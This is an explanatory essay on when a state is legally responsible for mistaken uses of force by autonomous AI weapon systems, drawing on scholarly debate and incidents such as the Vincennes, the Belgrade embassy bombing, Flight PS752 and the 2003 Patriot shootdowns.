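# Reasonable precautions for states building and testing autonomous AI systems that may use force

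## What is an autonomous system that may use force, and why do its makers' precautions matter?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose its targets and attack them by itself after a person has switched it on. Armed forces have fielded simple ones for decades, such as interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. States may before long let such a system resort to force, which means using armed force against another state when the two are not already fighting. A computer's classification of what a foreign ship or aircraft is doing could then start a conflict. If the classification is wrong, people may die and the victim state may shoot back. International lawyers have begun to ask when the state that fielded the system is responsible for such an error, and much of the answer depends on how carefully that state built and tested the system.

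Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has served as a White House legal adviser, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. State A builds a fleet of armed underwater vehicles to defend its coast. The vehicles stay at sea indefinitely and launch missiles at the source of any actual or imminent air or sea attack they detect. The military puts them through its standard tests, during development and then under realistic operational conditions, and deploys them. Later, two warships of State B cross State A's territorial sea. They are exercising the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross a state's coastal waters as long as they do not threaten its peace or security. The vehicles malfunction, classify the crossing as an imminent attack, and sink both ships.

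Deeks lists several ways this could happen. The builders may have used flawed data, or too little of it. The testers may have run tests that were too easy, or misread the results. Training may have left the system too sensitive to apparent threats. The people who deployed it may have known too little about the situations it suited, or sent it into an environment it was unfit for. The developers may also never find out why the vehicles fired. State A's fleet passed its tests, so the case depends on how good those tests were and what State A could fairly conclude from them.

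### Autonomous weapons, advisory tools and existing defences

The definition at the head of this section follows the one in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and find versions of it at Human Rights Watch and at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The definition depends on what a weapon can do without a person, not on its technology, so it includes landmines and missile interceptors. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad for most purposes. The breadth is less of a problem when the subject is the resort to force, because what matters there is whether a person made a decision between the classification and the missile launch.

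Lundgren and Wood's objection to the word "can" is stronger. On a strict reading, a definition based on what a system can do excludes a malfunctioning system, and a malfunction sank State B's ships. They would add "if properly functioning" so that the rules still cover a faulty weapon.

The Pentagon's directive also recognises weapons with more human involvement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The same hardware can belong to different categories. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), published on the US national security law site Just Security, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission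 unaided, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends partly on how a state chooses to use it, and the state has to answer for that choice as well as for the engineering.

A decision-support system, by contrast, supplies a prediction or recommendation, and a human decides. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) treat this as one of two ways AI may enter decisions to go to war. The other is automated self-defence, in which a state effectively delegates the start of the conflict to a machine. In practice, decision-support systems may differ less from autonomous ones than this suggests. Erskine and Miller point to automation bias, the human tendency to accept a computer's output, and an officer with only seconds to decide may approve whatever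 appears on the screen. But an investigator can still ask later what that officer believed and why.

The existing systems most similar to State A's fleet are the automated ones that defend ships and bases against missiles. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, describe the automated responses then in service as mostly fixed and defensive, reacting to an incoming threat and limiting the harm from it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that militaries have generally used autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and often under human supervision. An incoming missile is fairly easy to classify because few harmless objects fly at a ship that fast, and shooting it down kills nobody aboard.

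State A's vehicles have a harder task than interceptors because they roam, must predict what a crewed ship is about to do, and strike the ship itself. Experience with interceptors therefore applies to them only in part. Deeks, Lubell and Murray expected machine learning to extend automated self-defence in these ways, to a much wider range of settings and to counter-attack.

### How a trained model comes to fire

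Most of the causes on Deeks's list concern training and testing. To train a machine learning model, developers collect examples, such as sonar and radar records of ships, each with a label such as "attacking" or "not attacking". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be millions, until its outputs closely match the labels. The model then applies the statistical patterns it has learned to new data, without any written rule for what an attack looks like. These may not be the patterns a naval officer would look for. If most of the attacks in the collection took place at night, darkness alone may make the model more likely to label a harmless ship "attacking".

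A model can also do well on its training examples by fitting their quirks. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and test the trained model on them. Its error rate on these held-out examples is an estimate of how often it will err on new cases of the same kind.

The model usually outputs a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the designers choose a threshold above which the system acts. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives (harmless ships that score above it) but more false negatives (real attackers that score below it).

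A little arithmetic shows what the choice involves. Suppose the score *p* really is the probability that an attack is under way. Let *F* stand for the harm done by firing on a harmless ship and *M* for the harm suffered by failing to answer a real attack. Firing has the lower expected harm only when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the designers regard a needless sinking as nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 0.9. If they regard the two as equally bad, it is 0.5, and the system fires on anything slightly more likely than not to be hostile. This calculation does not capture all of the law on self-defence, and scores from trained models are often poor probabilities. For example, of all the ships that score 0.9, perhaps only seven in ten are attacking. But setting a threshold still requires someone to judge how much different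 people's losses count, long before any ship appears. Deeks's system could be oversensitive because its designers set the threshold too low, or because its training led it to give harmless ships scores that were too high.

Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Suppose State A's developers gathered their recordings in deep open water, but the fleet patrols a shallow strait where sound carries differently and merchant traffic is dense. Testing on the held-out examples would not reveal the problem, because they came from the same collection as the training examples. A model may make almost no errors on them but many in the strait. Distribution shift can also happen over time, since vehicles that stay at sea indefinitely will sooner or later encounter ship types and naval habits that did not exist when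 the data collection ended.

Trying to fix this by letting the model keep learning at sea would invalidate the testing, because the system in the water would no longer be the one that passed. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that can change its own program in this way almost certainly could not go through the evaluation that militaries must carry out before fielding it.

### The two bodies of law

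Two sets of international rules apply when State A's missiles launch. The law on the resort to force, also known by its Latin name *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". (The Security Council can also authorise force, and a state can consent to it on its own territory, but neither happened here.)

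Various states and scholars accept that a state may act against an imminent attack. Deeks and colleagues quote the classic wording from an 1842 letter by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who spoke of a need to respond that leaves no moment for deliberation. The speed of an automated response is most tempting in those circumstances.

Customary law adds conditions, two of which bear directly on design. Necessity requires that no reasonable alternative to force was available. Proportionality requires that the defensive force as a whole not exceed what stopping the attack justifies.

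International humanitarian law governs how a state uses force from the first shot of a conflict. Under its rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military targets. Its rule of proportionality, which differs from the self-defence rule of the same name, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Its rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also carry out a weapons review, a legal check under Article 36 of whether a new weapon could be used lawfully.

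Warships are military targets, so a missile strike that hits only a warship may comply with humanitarian law, but it can still be an unlawful resort to force because nobody was attacking. In Deeks's scenario, the vehicles had to predict whether a ship was going to attack or just pass by. A model that distinguished warships from ferries without error would not have prevented the sinkings.

### Why autonomy moves the inquiry back in time

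When an officer fires on a ship by mistake, investigators can ask what was on the radar, how long the officer had to think, and whether a sensible officer would have drawn the same conclusion. In State A's case, no officer decided to fire, and the missiles launched because a score crossed a threshold. The last people to exercise any judgment were those who chose the data, designed the tests, set the threshold and signed the deployment order, possibly years earlier and without any particular ship in mind. The ICRC (2026) says more generally that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

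A state has to take most of the precautions it can take before it deploys an autonomous weapon, but some remain possible afterwards. It can keep a supervisor on watch, monitor the fleet's behaviour and recall the fleet when conditions change, and a careful state would do some of this. But a supervisor who has to approve each launch makes the weapon semi-autonomous again, and a supervisor who has only a few seconds to stop a launch may achieve little.

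Diplomats working on autonomous weapons in wartime have been moving in the same direction. A UN group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for a possible agreement. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes duties in the group's July 2026 draft that apply throughout a weapon's life. States would have to test these systems in realistic and variable environments and ensure that the functions which identify, select and engage targets are adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC calls these duties essential for meaningful human control. They are good evidence of where governments and humanitarian lawyers think care is needed, but they do not settle what the law on the resort to force requires, because the group was concerned with humanitarian law. Erskine and Miller note that scholars and policymakers have concentrated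 on AI in the conduct of war and relatively neglected its role in starting one.

The inquiry into earlier conduct matters most when nobody can explain the error. Deeks, Lubell and Murray warned in 2018 that a state relying on machine learning might be unable, not just unwilling, to explain why its system acted as it did. Such a state cannot point to an understandable mistake, as an officer might, but it can produce records of where the data came from, which tests it ran, who read the results and why they approved deployment.

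Deeks tentatively holds that a state must have acted in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, which three kinds of measures would show. First, when building and testing the system, a reasonable state trains it on enough high-quality data, tests it thoroughly in development and under operational conditions, and allows for the possible presence of other states' autonomous systems. It also ensures that the system uses force only when necessary and in proportion to the attack. Second, it conducts a thorough weapons review that covers both the use of the vehicles as such and how they operate. Third, it makes additional checks before deployment, which include establishing very high confidence in the system's performance, having friendly hackers try to break into it, and testing it against an opposing AI system.

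Deeks expects this last group of measures to be more controversial. If states think these measures go beyond what reasonableness requires, Deeks would still have states adopt them, under a higher "abundance of caution" standard. Deeks offers all of this as a starting point. There is very little state practice in this area, and Deeks found no earlier writing on the standard of care for AI in self-defence. Deeks covers the measures in only a few sentences and gives no figure for how much data is sufficient or how high "very high" confidence has to be.

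## When does a mistaken use of force make a state responsible?

State A's underwater vehicles sank two warships that were only passing through. Whether State A broke international law depends on the standard of care, meaning how hard a state must try to comply with a rule to avoid responsibility if it fails. The UN Charter sets no such standard for the resort to force, and neither do the general articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body, drew up in 2001. Under those articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and whether fault matters depends on the obligation.

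Lawyers have therefore had to argue from the Charter's wording, a few judgments and what governments said after earlier errors. Those errors were mistakes of fact, meaning false beliefs such as that an airliner was an attacking aircraft. Sen and Ahmad (2021), in *The Downing of Flight PS752*, set out three possible rules. A state might escape responsibility whenever its mistake was honest, only when the mistake was also reasonable, or never. Sen and Ahmad reject the honesty rule because the victim would have to prove what the other side really believed. That rule would also be hard to apply to State A's fleet, since no officer held any belief about State B's ships.

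### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a state is responsible for a wrongful result however much care it took. The case for this standard begins with the text of Article 2(4), which prohibits force, and Article 51, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" without mentioning what the defending state believed. No attack occurred when State B's ships crossed the territorial sea. On this reading, State A had no right of self-defence, and the quality of its testing does not affect whether it broke the law.

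In 1987 and 1988, US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf and claimed self-defence. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'" (paragraph 73). It also put the burden of proving an armed attack on the state claiming self-defence. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, combines this with the Court's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which held that defensive force must be necessary to respond to an armed attack. Force cannot be necessary to respond to an attack that never happened, so force used in the mistaken belief that one has happened does not normally count as self-defence, even if the mistake was reasonable.

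Leys further argues that, for autonomous systems, a rule about what actually happened is easier to apply than a rule about beliefs, because investigators cannot question a trained model as they could a soldier. Leys also expects a rule about what happened to push states towards weapons that record more of what they detect, because a state that cannot prove that the attack happened loses its defence.

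The *Oil Platforms* passage carries less weight against a reasonable-mistake rule than its wording suggests. The Court was rejecting an American argument that judges should give a state some latitude in deciding what its own security requires. A reasonable-mistake rule doesn't give states that latitude, because judges decide what a reasonable state would have believed. The United States also hadn't pleaded that it hit the platforms because of a factual error, so the Court didn't need to rule on one.

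Imminent attacks are a harder problem for strict liability. If a state may strike before it is attacked, its right to do so depends on a forecast, which can be sound even if the attack never comes. Suppose the captain of one of State B's ships had begun preparing a launch and then decided against it. To determine whether an attack was really imminent, a tribunal would have to judge how likely it was, and choose whether to base that judgment on everything known now or on what State A could have known at the time.

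### Honest and reasonable mistake

Marko Milanovic, the international lawyer who has written most on the question, chose the second body of evidence. In three posts on the blog EJIL:Talk! in January 2020, he tentatively suggested that the law on the resort to force might allow for a mistake that was both honest and objectively reasonable. The allowance would cover only "on-the-spot defensive reactions" that meet Webster's test of an instant and overwhelming need. It would not cover a government that deliberated for weeks and then struck on bad intelligence.

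Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar view in its commentary on Rule 71. A state acting in self-defence must have reasonably determined that an armed attack has occurred or is about to occur. Whether that determination was reasonable depends on the information available when the state made it, not on what came to light later.

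The argument for this rule is that people can only follow the law based on what they are able to know. A state facing what looks exactly like an attack has the same evidence whether or not the attack is real. Under strict liability, its response is lawful in one case and unlawful in the other, but the state has no way of finding out which case it is in. The objective reasonableness standard instead compares its response with what a reasonable state would have believed and done with the same information, so a negligent or reckless mistake still fails the test.

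Deeks's standard for autonomous systems follows the same rule and would also apply when a machine only advises. Deeks and Milanovic both meant to open a discussion, and Milanovic called the posts a "conversation starter".

Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue in *"Mistakes" in War* that the distinction between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes is hard to apply because it doesn't include a way to tell them apart. They read Milanovic's test as close to negligence, where the actor should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reasonableness standard also covers recklessness, which is worse because the actor knew of the risk and went ahead. State A's developers may have been negligent if they never considered how sonar behaves in a shallow strait, and they were reckless if they saw poor results there and deployed the fleet anyway.

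Vidmar treats self-defence as a justification, which makes an act lawful, and asks whether international law also has room for excuses, which leave the act wrongful but spare the actor blame. If State A's mistaken launch were justified, State B's sailors would be shooting down missiles that State A had a right to fire, which seems perverse. Treating the mistake as an excuse avoids that result, because the launch would still be wrongful. One obstacle to recognising excuses is that no court has compulsory power to consider them case by case.

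### Intent, causation and the foreseeable malfunction

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, starts from Article 2(4) instead of Article 51. The issue there is whether a state that never meant to strike another state has breached the prohibition on force at all. Most writers on the subject think that some kind of intent is necessary, and Buchan separates three versions of the idea:

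- Specific intent: the state breaches the rule only if it meant to hit a particular target in another state and did hit it.
- Hostile intent: the state must have meant to use force against the state it struck. Hitting the wrong building in that state is still a breach, but hitting a third state by mistake is not.
- General intent: it is enough that the state launched an operation meaning to use force, wherever the force landed. A missile that a technical fault launches by accident falls outside the rule.

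State A would not be responsible under the first two versions, because it had no hostile intent toward State B or its ships when it deployed the fleet. The result under general intent is less clear. State A intended its vehicles to fire at anything they classified as an attacker, and they did, but nobody intended them to fire at ships in innocent passage.

The view that a use of force requires hostile intent has the most support among writers who have addressed the point. Some of them argue from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy and so presupposed a purpose. Buchan replies that the UN Charter bans force in general, which is much wider than war. Others argue that force is arguably a form of intervention, and that the principle of non-intervention forbids coercion, which cannot be accidental. Buchan replies that the two rules separated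 long ago, and that non-intervention now concerns coercion while the ban on force concerns violence. Buchan also rejects the argument that a use of force must require intent because a threat of force does and both appear in the same article.

Buchan concludes that Article 2(4) rests on objective responsibility, so a state can breach it without intent or negligence. The main evidence is that many governments have recently published statements on how the law applies to cyber operations, and none of them makes intent or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". Buchan adds that an intent requirement would leave victims of AI errors unprotected, and that a state's intent is very hard to prove.

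This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because governments writing about the side effects of hacking were not thinking about mistaken self-defence. Their silence on fault may mean only that they had not considered it. The argument also leaves open the case of a captain who deliberately fires on an aircraft, where the intent to use force is plain and the mistake concerns the reason for using it. A lawyer could accept everything Buchan writes about Article 2(4) and still hold that a reasonable mistake brings the state within Article 51.

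Buchan uses causation to limit objective responsibility, which otherwise resembles strict liability. The state's conduct must be a factual cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. This is easy to show for any weapon the state deployed. The conduct must also be a legal cause, which is a judgment about whether the link is close enough for responsibility to be fair. Among the tests courts have used for this, "directness" leaves out indirect harm and "proximity" is vague, so Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the forcible effects in the ordinary course of events.

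A state is responsible if it flies a surveillance drone over a neighbour despite a storm forecast and the drone crashes and hurts people, but not if the forecast was good and freak weather brought the drone down. The same test of foreseeability applies to software. A state that deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing cannot predict what the system will do, so Buchan would treat almost any resulting harm as foreseeable.

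Careful work before deployment also matters under this approach, but a state that took every reasonable step is still responsible if the harm remained foreseeable. In Buchan's example, a state plants an AI cyber tool in a nuclear facility's isolated network and takes reasonable steps to confine it there, but a technician accidentally lets it out and it damages systems in other countries. The state is responsible because such escapes are a known risk.

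A hypothetical example shows how this differs from the reasonable-mistake rule. Suppose 5,000 ships pass State A's fleet each year, and excellent tests show that the fleet will wrongly attack one in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%, in the first year and about 92% within five years. A tribunal might find it reasonable to accept that error rate, for instance if human crews did worse. But State A could hardly call the sinking unforeseeable when it was likely to happen eventually. The result depends largely on whether the tribunal considers a single passage or the fleet's whole service, and Buchan's examples do not settle that.

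The rival rules would treat State A roughly as follows:

| Rule | Poor testing | Careful testing, known error rate | Careful testing, unforeseeable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Objective responsibility, limited by foreseeability | Responsible | Probably responsible | Not responsible |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | Responsible | Depends on whether accepting the rate was reasonable | Not responsible |
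| Hostile intent required | No breach | No breach | No breach |

State A might try to avoid responsibility by arguing that the machine's act was not its own. Leys expects states to be tempted by this argument, particularly when they want a way out of a crisis. The argument looks weak because State A's navy deployed the vehicles. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's conduct even when they exceed their authority.

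### The *Vincennes*, Belgrade and Flight PS752

Governments have made similar mistakes with people in control. In the oldest example in the literature, a Russian fleet fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in 1904, believing they were Japanese torpedo boats. Sen and Ahmad, who were law students when they wrote, cite the commission of inquiry as authority for strict liability because it found the firing unjustifiable without finding the admiral negligent. The inquiry is weak authority for interpreting the UN Charter, which states adopted four decades later.

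The most discussed case is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed the aircraft was an Iranian fighter, and it had not answered repeated radio warnings. Buchan and Leys trace the error to the ship's computerised Aegis air-defence system. But the US Navy's own 1988 investigation found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code, while crew members were reporting a descending aircraft with a military code.

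That record makes the case hard to cite as a model of reasonable mistake if the test is the information available at the time, because the information aboard the ship pointed to an airliner. The US Defense Department nevertheless attributed the disaster to an honest and reasonable mistake, and the United States claimed self-defence before the ICJ. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate, but argued in the alternative that any misidentification amounted to "gross negligence and recklessness" and would have made the shooting no less unlawful. This alternative argument gives some support to both a negligence standard and strict liability.

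Other governments were divided. Deeks, relying on Milanovic, lists the United Kingdom, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, Germany and Brazil as seeming to accept that a mistake of this kind might not make a state responsible. Sen and Ahmad call the positions taken in the Security Council contradictory. They add that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, condemned the use of force against a civilian aircraft without ruling on whether the mistake was honest or reasonable. Iran and the United States settled in 1996, before the ICJ decided the case. According to Papp (2016), the Court had by then never decided the merits of a case about an attack on an aircraft.

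In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed several Chinese nationals. The crew thought they were hitting a Yugoslav military supply directorate. The CIA had revised the map used for the strike in both 1997 and 1998, but the map still did not show where the embassy had moved in 1996. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law, but did not cite Article 2(4). Supporters of the hostile-intent view take this omission as a sign that China did not consider the bombing a prohibited use of force against it, since the United States had meant to strike Yugoslavia.

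Buchan reads the Security Council record differently. China said the embassy had been "attacked" and held NATO responsible "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq alleged a violation of the Charter. None of them dwelt on fault, so Buchan finds objective responsibility the most convincing explanation, ahead of general intent and negligence. These statements are weak evidence, though, because diplomats made them in anger the day after the bombing.

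They also cannot show which of the rival rules is correct. Milanovic regards the Belgrade error as honest but probably not reasonable, because the Americans could have taken many feasible precautions. The United States would then be responsible under both the reasonable-mistake rule and strict liability. The case is more useful for showing that the carelessness can lie with people other than those who carry out the attack. The aircrew had little chance of discovering the error in the air, and the people who could have prevented it were those who maintained the map.

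Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Hours earlier it had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, and it expected retaliation. It moved air-defence units near Tehran's airport but kept the airport open, relying on a communication link between the units and air traffic services. Less than two minutes after take-off, one unit mistook the airliner for a target. The link failed and the unit fired. Iran's accident investigators also blamed the unit's crew for not realigning its radar after moving it. Milanovic concluded that the mistake, even if honest, was not reasonable.

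The ICJ could decide the litigation over PS752 without ruling on mistaken self-defence under the Charter, because both cases rest on aviation treaties. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the ICJ in July 2023 under the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. In January 2024 they took a separate complaint to ICAO's governing council. The council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the ICJ the following month.

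### Mistakes in wartime

Humanitarian law gives more guidance on errors. Tribunals and military manuals commonly use the reasonable commander test, which asks whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have made the same decision. Whoever applies the test must try to ignore information that emerged later. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable.

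Another incident from the 1999 campaign, which Hathaway and Khan recount from Milanovic's posts, shows how the test works. A NATO pilot launched a guided bomb at a lawful target, a railway bridge at Grdelica, without knowing that a train was about to cross. The bomb hit the train. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing, fired again and hit the train a second time. Ten people died. By the second shot the pilot knew about the train, which changed what counted as reasonable. The committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal split over whether that shot was reckless, though it agreed that the incident did not merit an investigation.

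Scholars disagree about how to adapt the test to machines. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023) argue that the standard for targeting decisions is due diligence, and that a machine making those decisions in place of a person must meet at least that standard.

Rebecca Crootof (2016) and Yaël Ronen (2009) proposed strict liability for serious violations. Crootof worries that a machine can cause an atrocity that is not a war crime, because a machine has no intentions. Under the "war torts" scheme that Leys describes, the state would owe compensation without having to accept moral blame. States have not adopted strict liability.

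The wartime rules only partly fit a state's decision to resort to force. Attackers in war have an express duty to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so an unreasonable mistake nearly always breaches a written rule. The Charter contains no such duty. Force against the enemy's military is also generally lawful in war, whereas force between states at peace is prohibited by default. A tribunal could borrow the method of the reasonable commander test and still demand more care before a state first uses force than during an ongoing war.

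### From a reasonable officer to a reasonable state

When State A's missiles launched, nobody in State A believed that State B was attacking. Deeks therefore asks whether the machine's error is equivalent to an honest and reasonable mistake, and judges this by the precautions State A took. The question is then whether officials reasonably believed, when they deployed the fleet, that it would fire only at real attackers.

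Human rights law offers a precedent for judging the preparation separately from the shot. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA whom they wrongly believed were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the soldiers' belief but found the United Kingdom in breach, by ten votes to nine, because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation without allowing enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The judgment therefore does not support the proposition for which Sen and Ahmad cite it, that an honest belief excuses the state. The case concerned the right to life and not the Charter, but the reasoning suits a weapon whose every shot is planned in advance.

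Once the inquiry moves to design, a tribunal could compare the vehicle's decision with that of a reasonable officer who had the same sonar data, or State A's development programme with that of a reasonable state. The results can differ, because a well-tested system may still make a mistake that no competent officer would make. It is also possible for a badly tested system to fire in circumstances that would have misled any officer. Deeks's approach mostly makes the second comparison. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders's view that a machine must meet the standard of the person it replaces lends some support to the first.

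Milanovic's limit to on-the-spot reactions is also hard to apply here, because the vehicles responded in an instant but the people who chose their data and thresholds had months or years to think. If the law excuses error because a defender under pressure has no time to deliberate, there is less reason to excuse State A's engineers. This seems to me the strongest reason for demanding more of a designer than of an officer on watch.

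A programme also produces many decisions, so its errors can form a pattern. Hathaway and Khan criticise legal scholars for treating mistaken strikes as isolated events. They examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the cases the military judged credible, but *New York Times* reporters found it to be a major factor in 17% of the incidents whose sites they visited. The two samples differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of any undercounting. Still, a state that investigates its errors poorly will lack a reliable estimate of how often they happen and will struggle to show that its confidence in a system was reasonable.

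The most serious objection is that there are few examples of how a "reasonable state" behaves, whereas a tribunal can judge what a reasonable commander would do from the manuals, training and habits of many armed forces. Custom requires consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, and Sen and Ahmad consider a rule excusing reasonable mistakes to be "emerging" at best. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) describes the Charter's provisions on force as often brief and vague, and notes that states and the Security Council have not applied them uniformly. In a case that Cameroon brought in 1994, Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" and "reasonable mistake" about who owned the Bakassi peninsula, but the ICJ decided the dispute without ruling on that plea.

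The same shortage of practice weakens the case for strict liability, but less so, because its supporters can rely on the text of Article 51 while their opponents have to establish an exception. Deeks's standard is best seen as a plausible proposal that several governments have come close to endorsing. A tribunal that adopted it would have to determine what a reasonable state does from how armed forces already test weapons and what engineers know about how trained systems fail.

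## Which errors should a state expect before it builds such a system?

Investigators have published detailed accounts of several mistaken attacks that involved automated or AI-assisted weapons, and a reasonable state would read them before building its own system. A state can hardly call an error unforeseeable if it has already been documented, and will struggle to call its own mistake reasonable if it took no steps to prevent a known fault.

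Accidents and trials since 2003 suggest six types of error, which often occur together:

- Wrong or stale data: the system or its users rely on information that is false or out of date, like the map behind the Belgrade embassy bombing.
- Misclassification: the system takes an object for something else, such as an aircraft for a missile.
- Misread intent: the system or its user identifies the object correctly but misjudges what it is doing, as State A's vehicles did with State B's passing warships.
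- Overconfidence: the system's scores are higher than its accuracy justifies.
- Use outside the operating envelope, meaning the stated places, conditions, targets and durations for which its makers designed and tested it.
- Human deference to the machine: people accept an output without checking it, or assume that the system makes checks which it does not make.

Sabotage and clashes between two states' machines raise separate problems.

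### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks, classifies and shoots down incoming objects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017), killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer applied criteria that people had programmed into it, so these errors did not depend on machine learning.

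The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). On the night of 22 March, the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge through the IFF ("identification friend or foe") system, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. They got no reply and, with about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

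The misclassification happened because the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. Royal Air Force investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The designers could probably have found the problem before the war by testing the criteria against the approach paths of coalition aircraft with no IFF reply.

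The reply was missing because the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start and found it working. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code, but it had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain and left its crew without a wider picture of the air traffic. (In the inquiry, "autonomous" operation means this isolation, not autonomy in the software.) The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either might have saved the aircraft by alerting the aircrew to the fault, so that they could follow the existing procedures for flying without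 IFF.

The crew's deference to the system also contributed. The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on Iraqi threats or on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened. But distrusting the machine is not a general remedy, because the crew of the *Vincennes* made its mistake even though the computer was right.

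*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the battery had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A tribunal that examined only the minute before the launch might find little to criticise. But the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training syllabus, which other people had written, contributed to the accident.

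The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board often had too little data to establish exact causes, which is a reason to build good recorders into such systems. But it found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. This was no surprise to the board, because many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. On the question of state responsibility, this may be the most damaging finding in the Patriot record, because it points towards recklessness and not just negligence.

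The board also found that the Patriot's design did not fit the war it was used in. Its largely automatic operating mode suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of fighting the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriot performed well against the missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable one, but its makers had prepared it less well for airspace with so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

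That ratio can make even an accurate classifier unreliable. Suppose a system detects every real missile and wrongly flags one friendly flight in 1,000. The 4,000 friendly flights for each missile would produce four false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be real. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the system could wrongly flag at most one friendly flight in 36,000.

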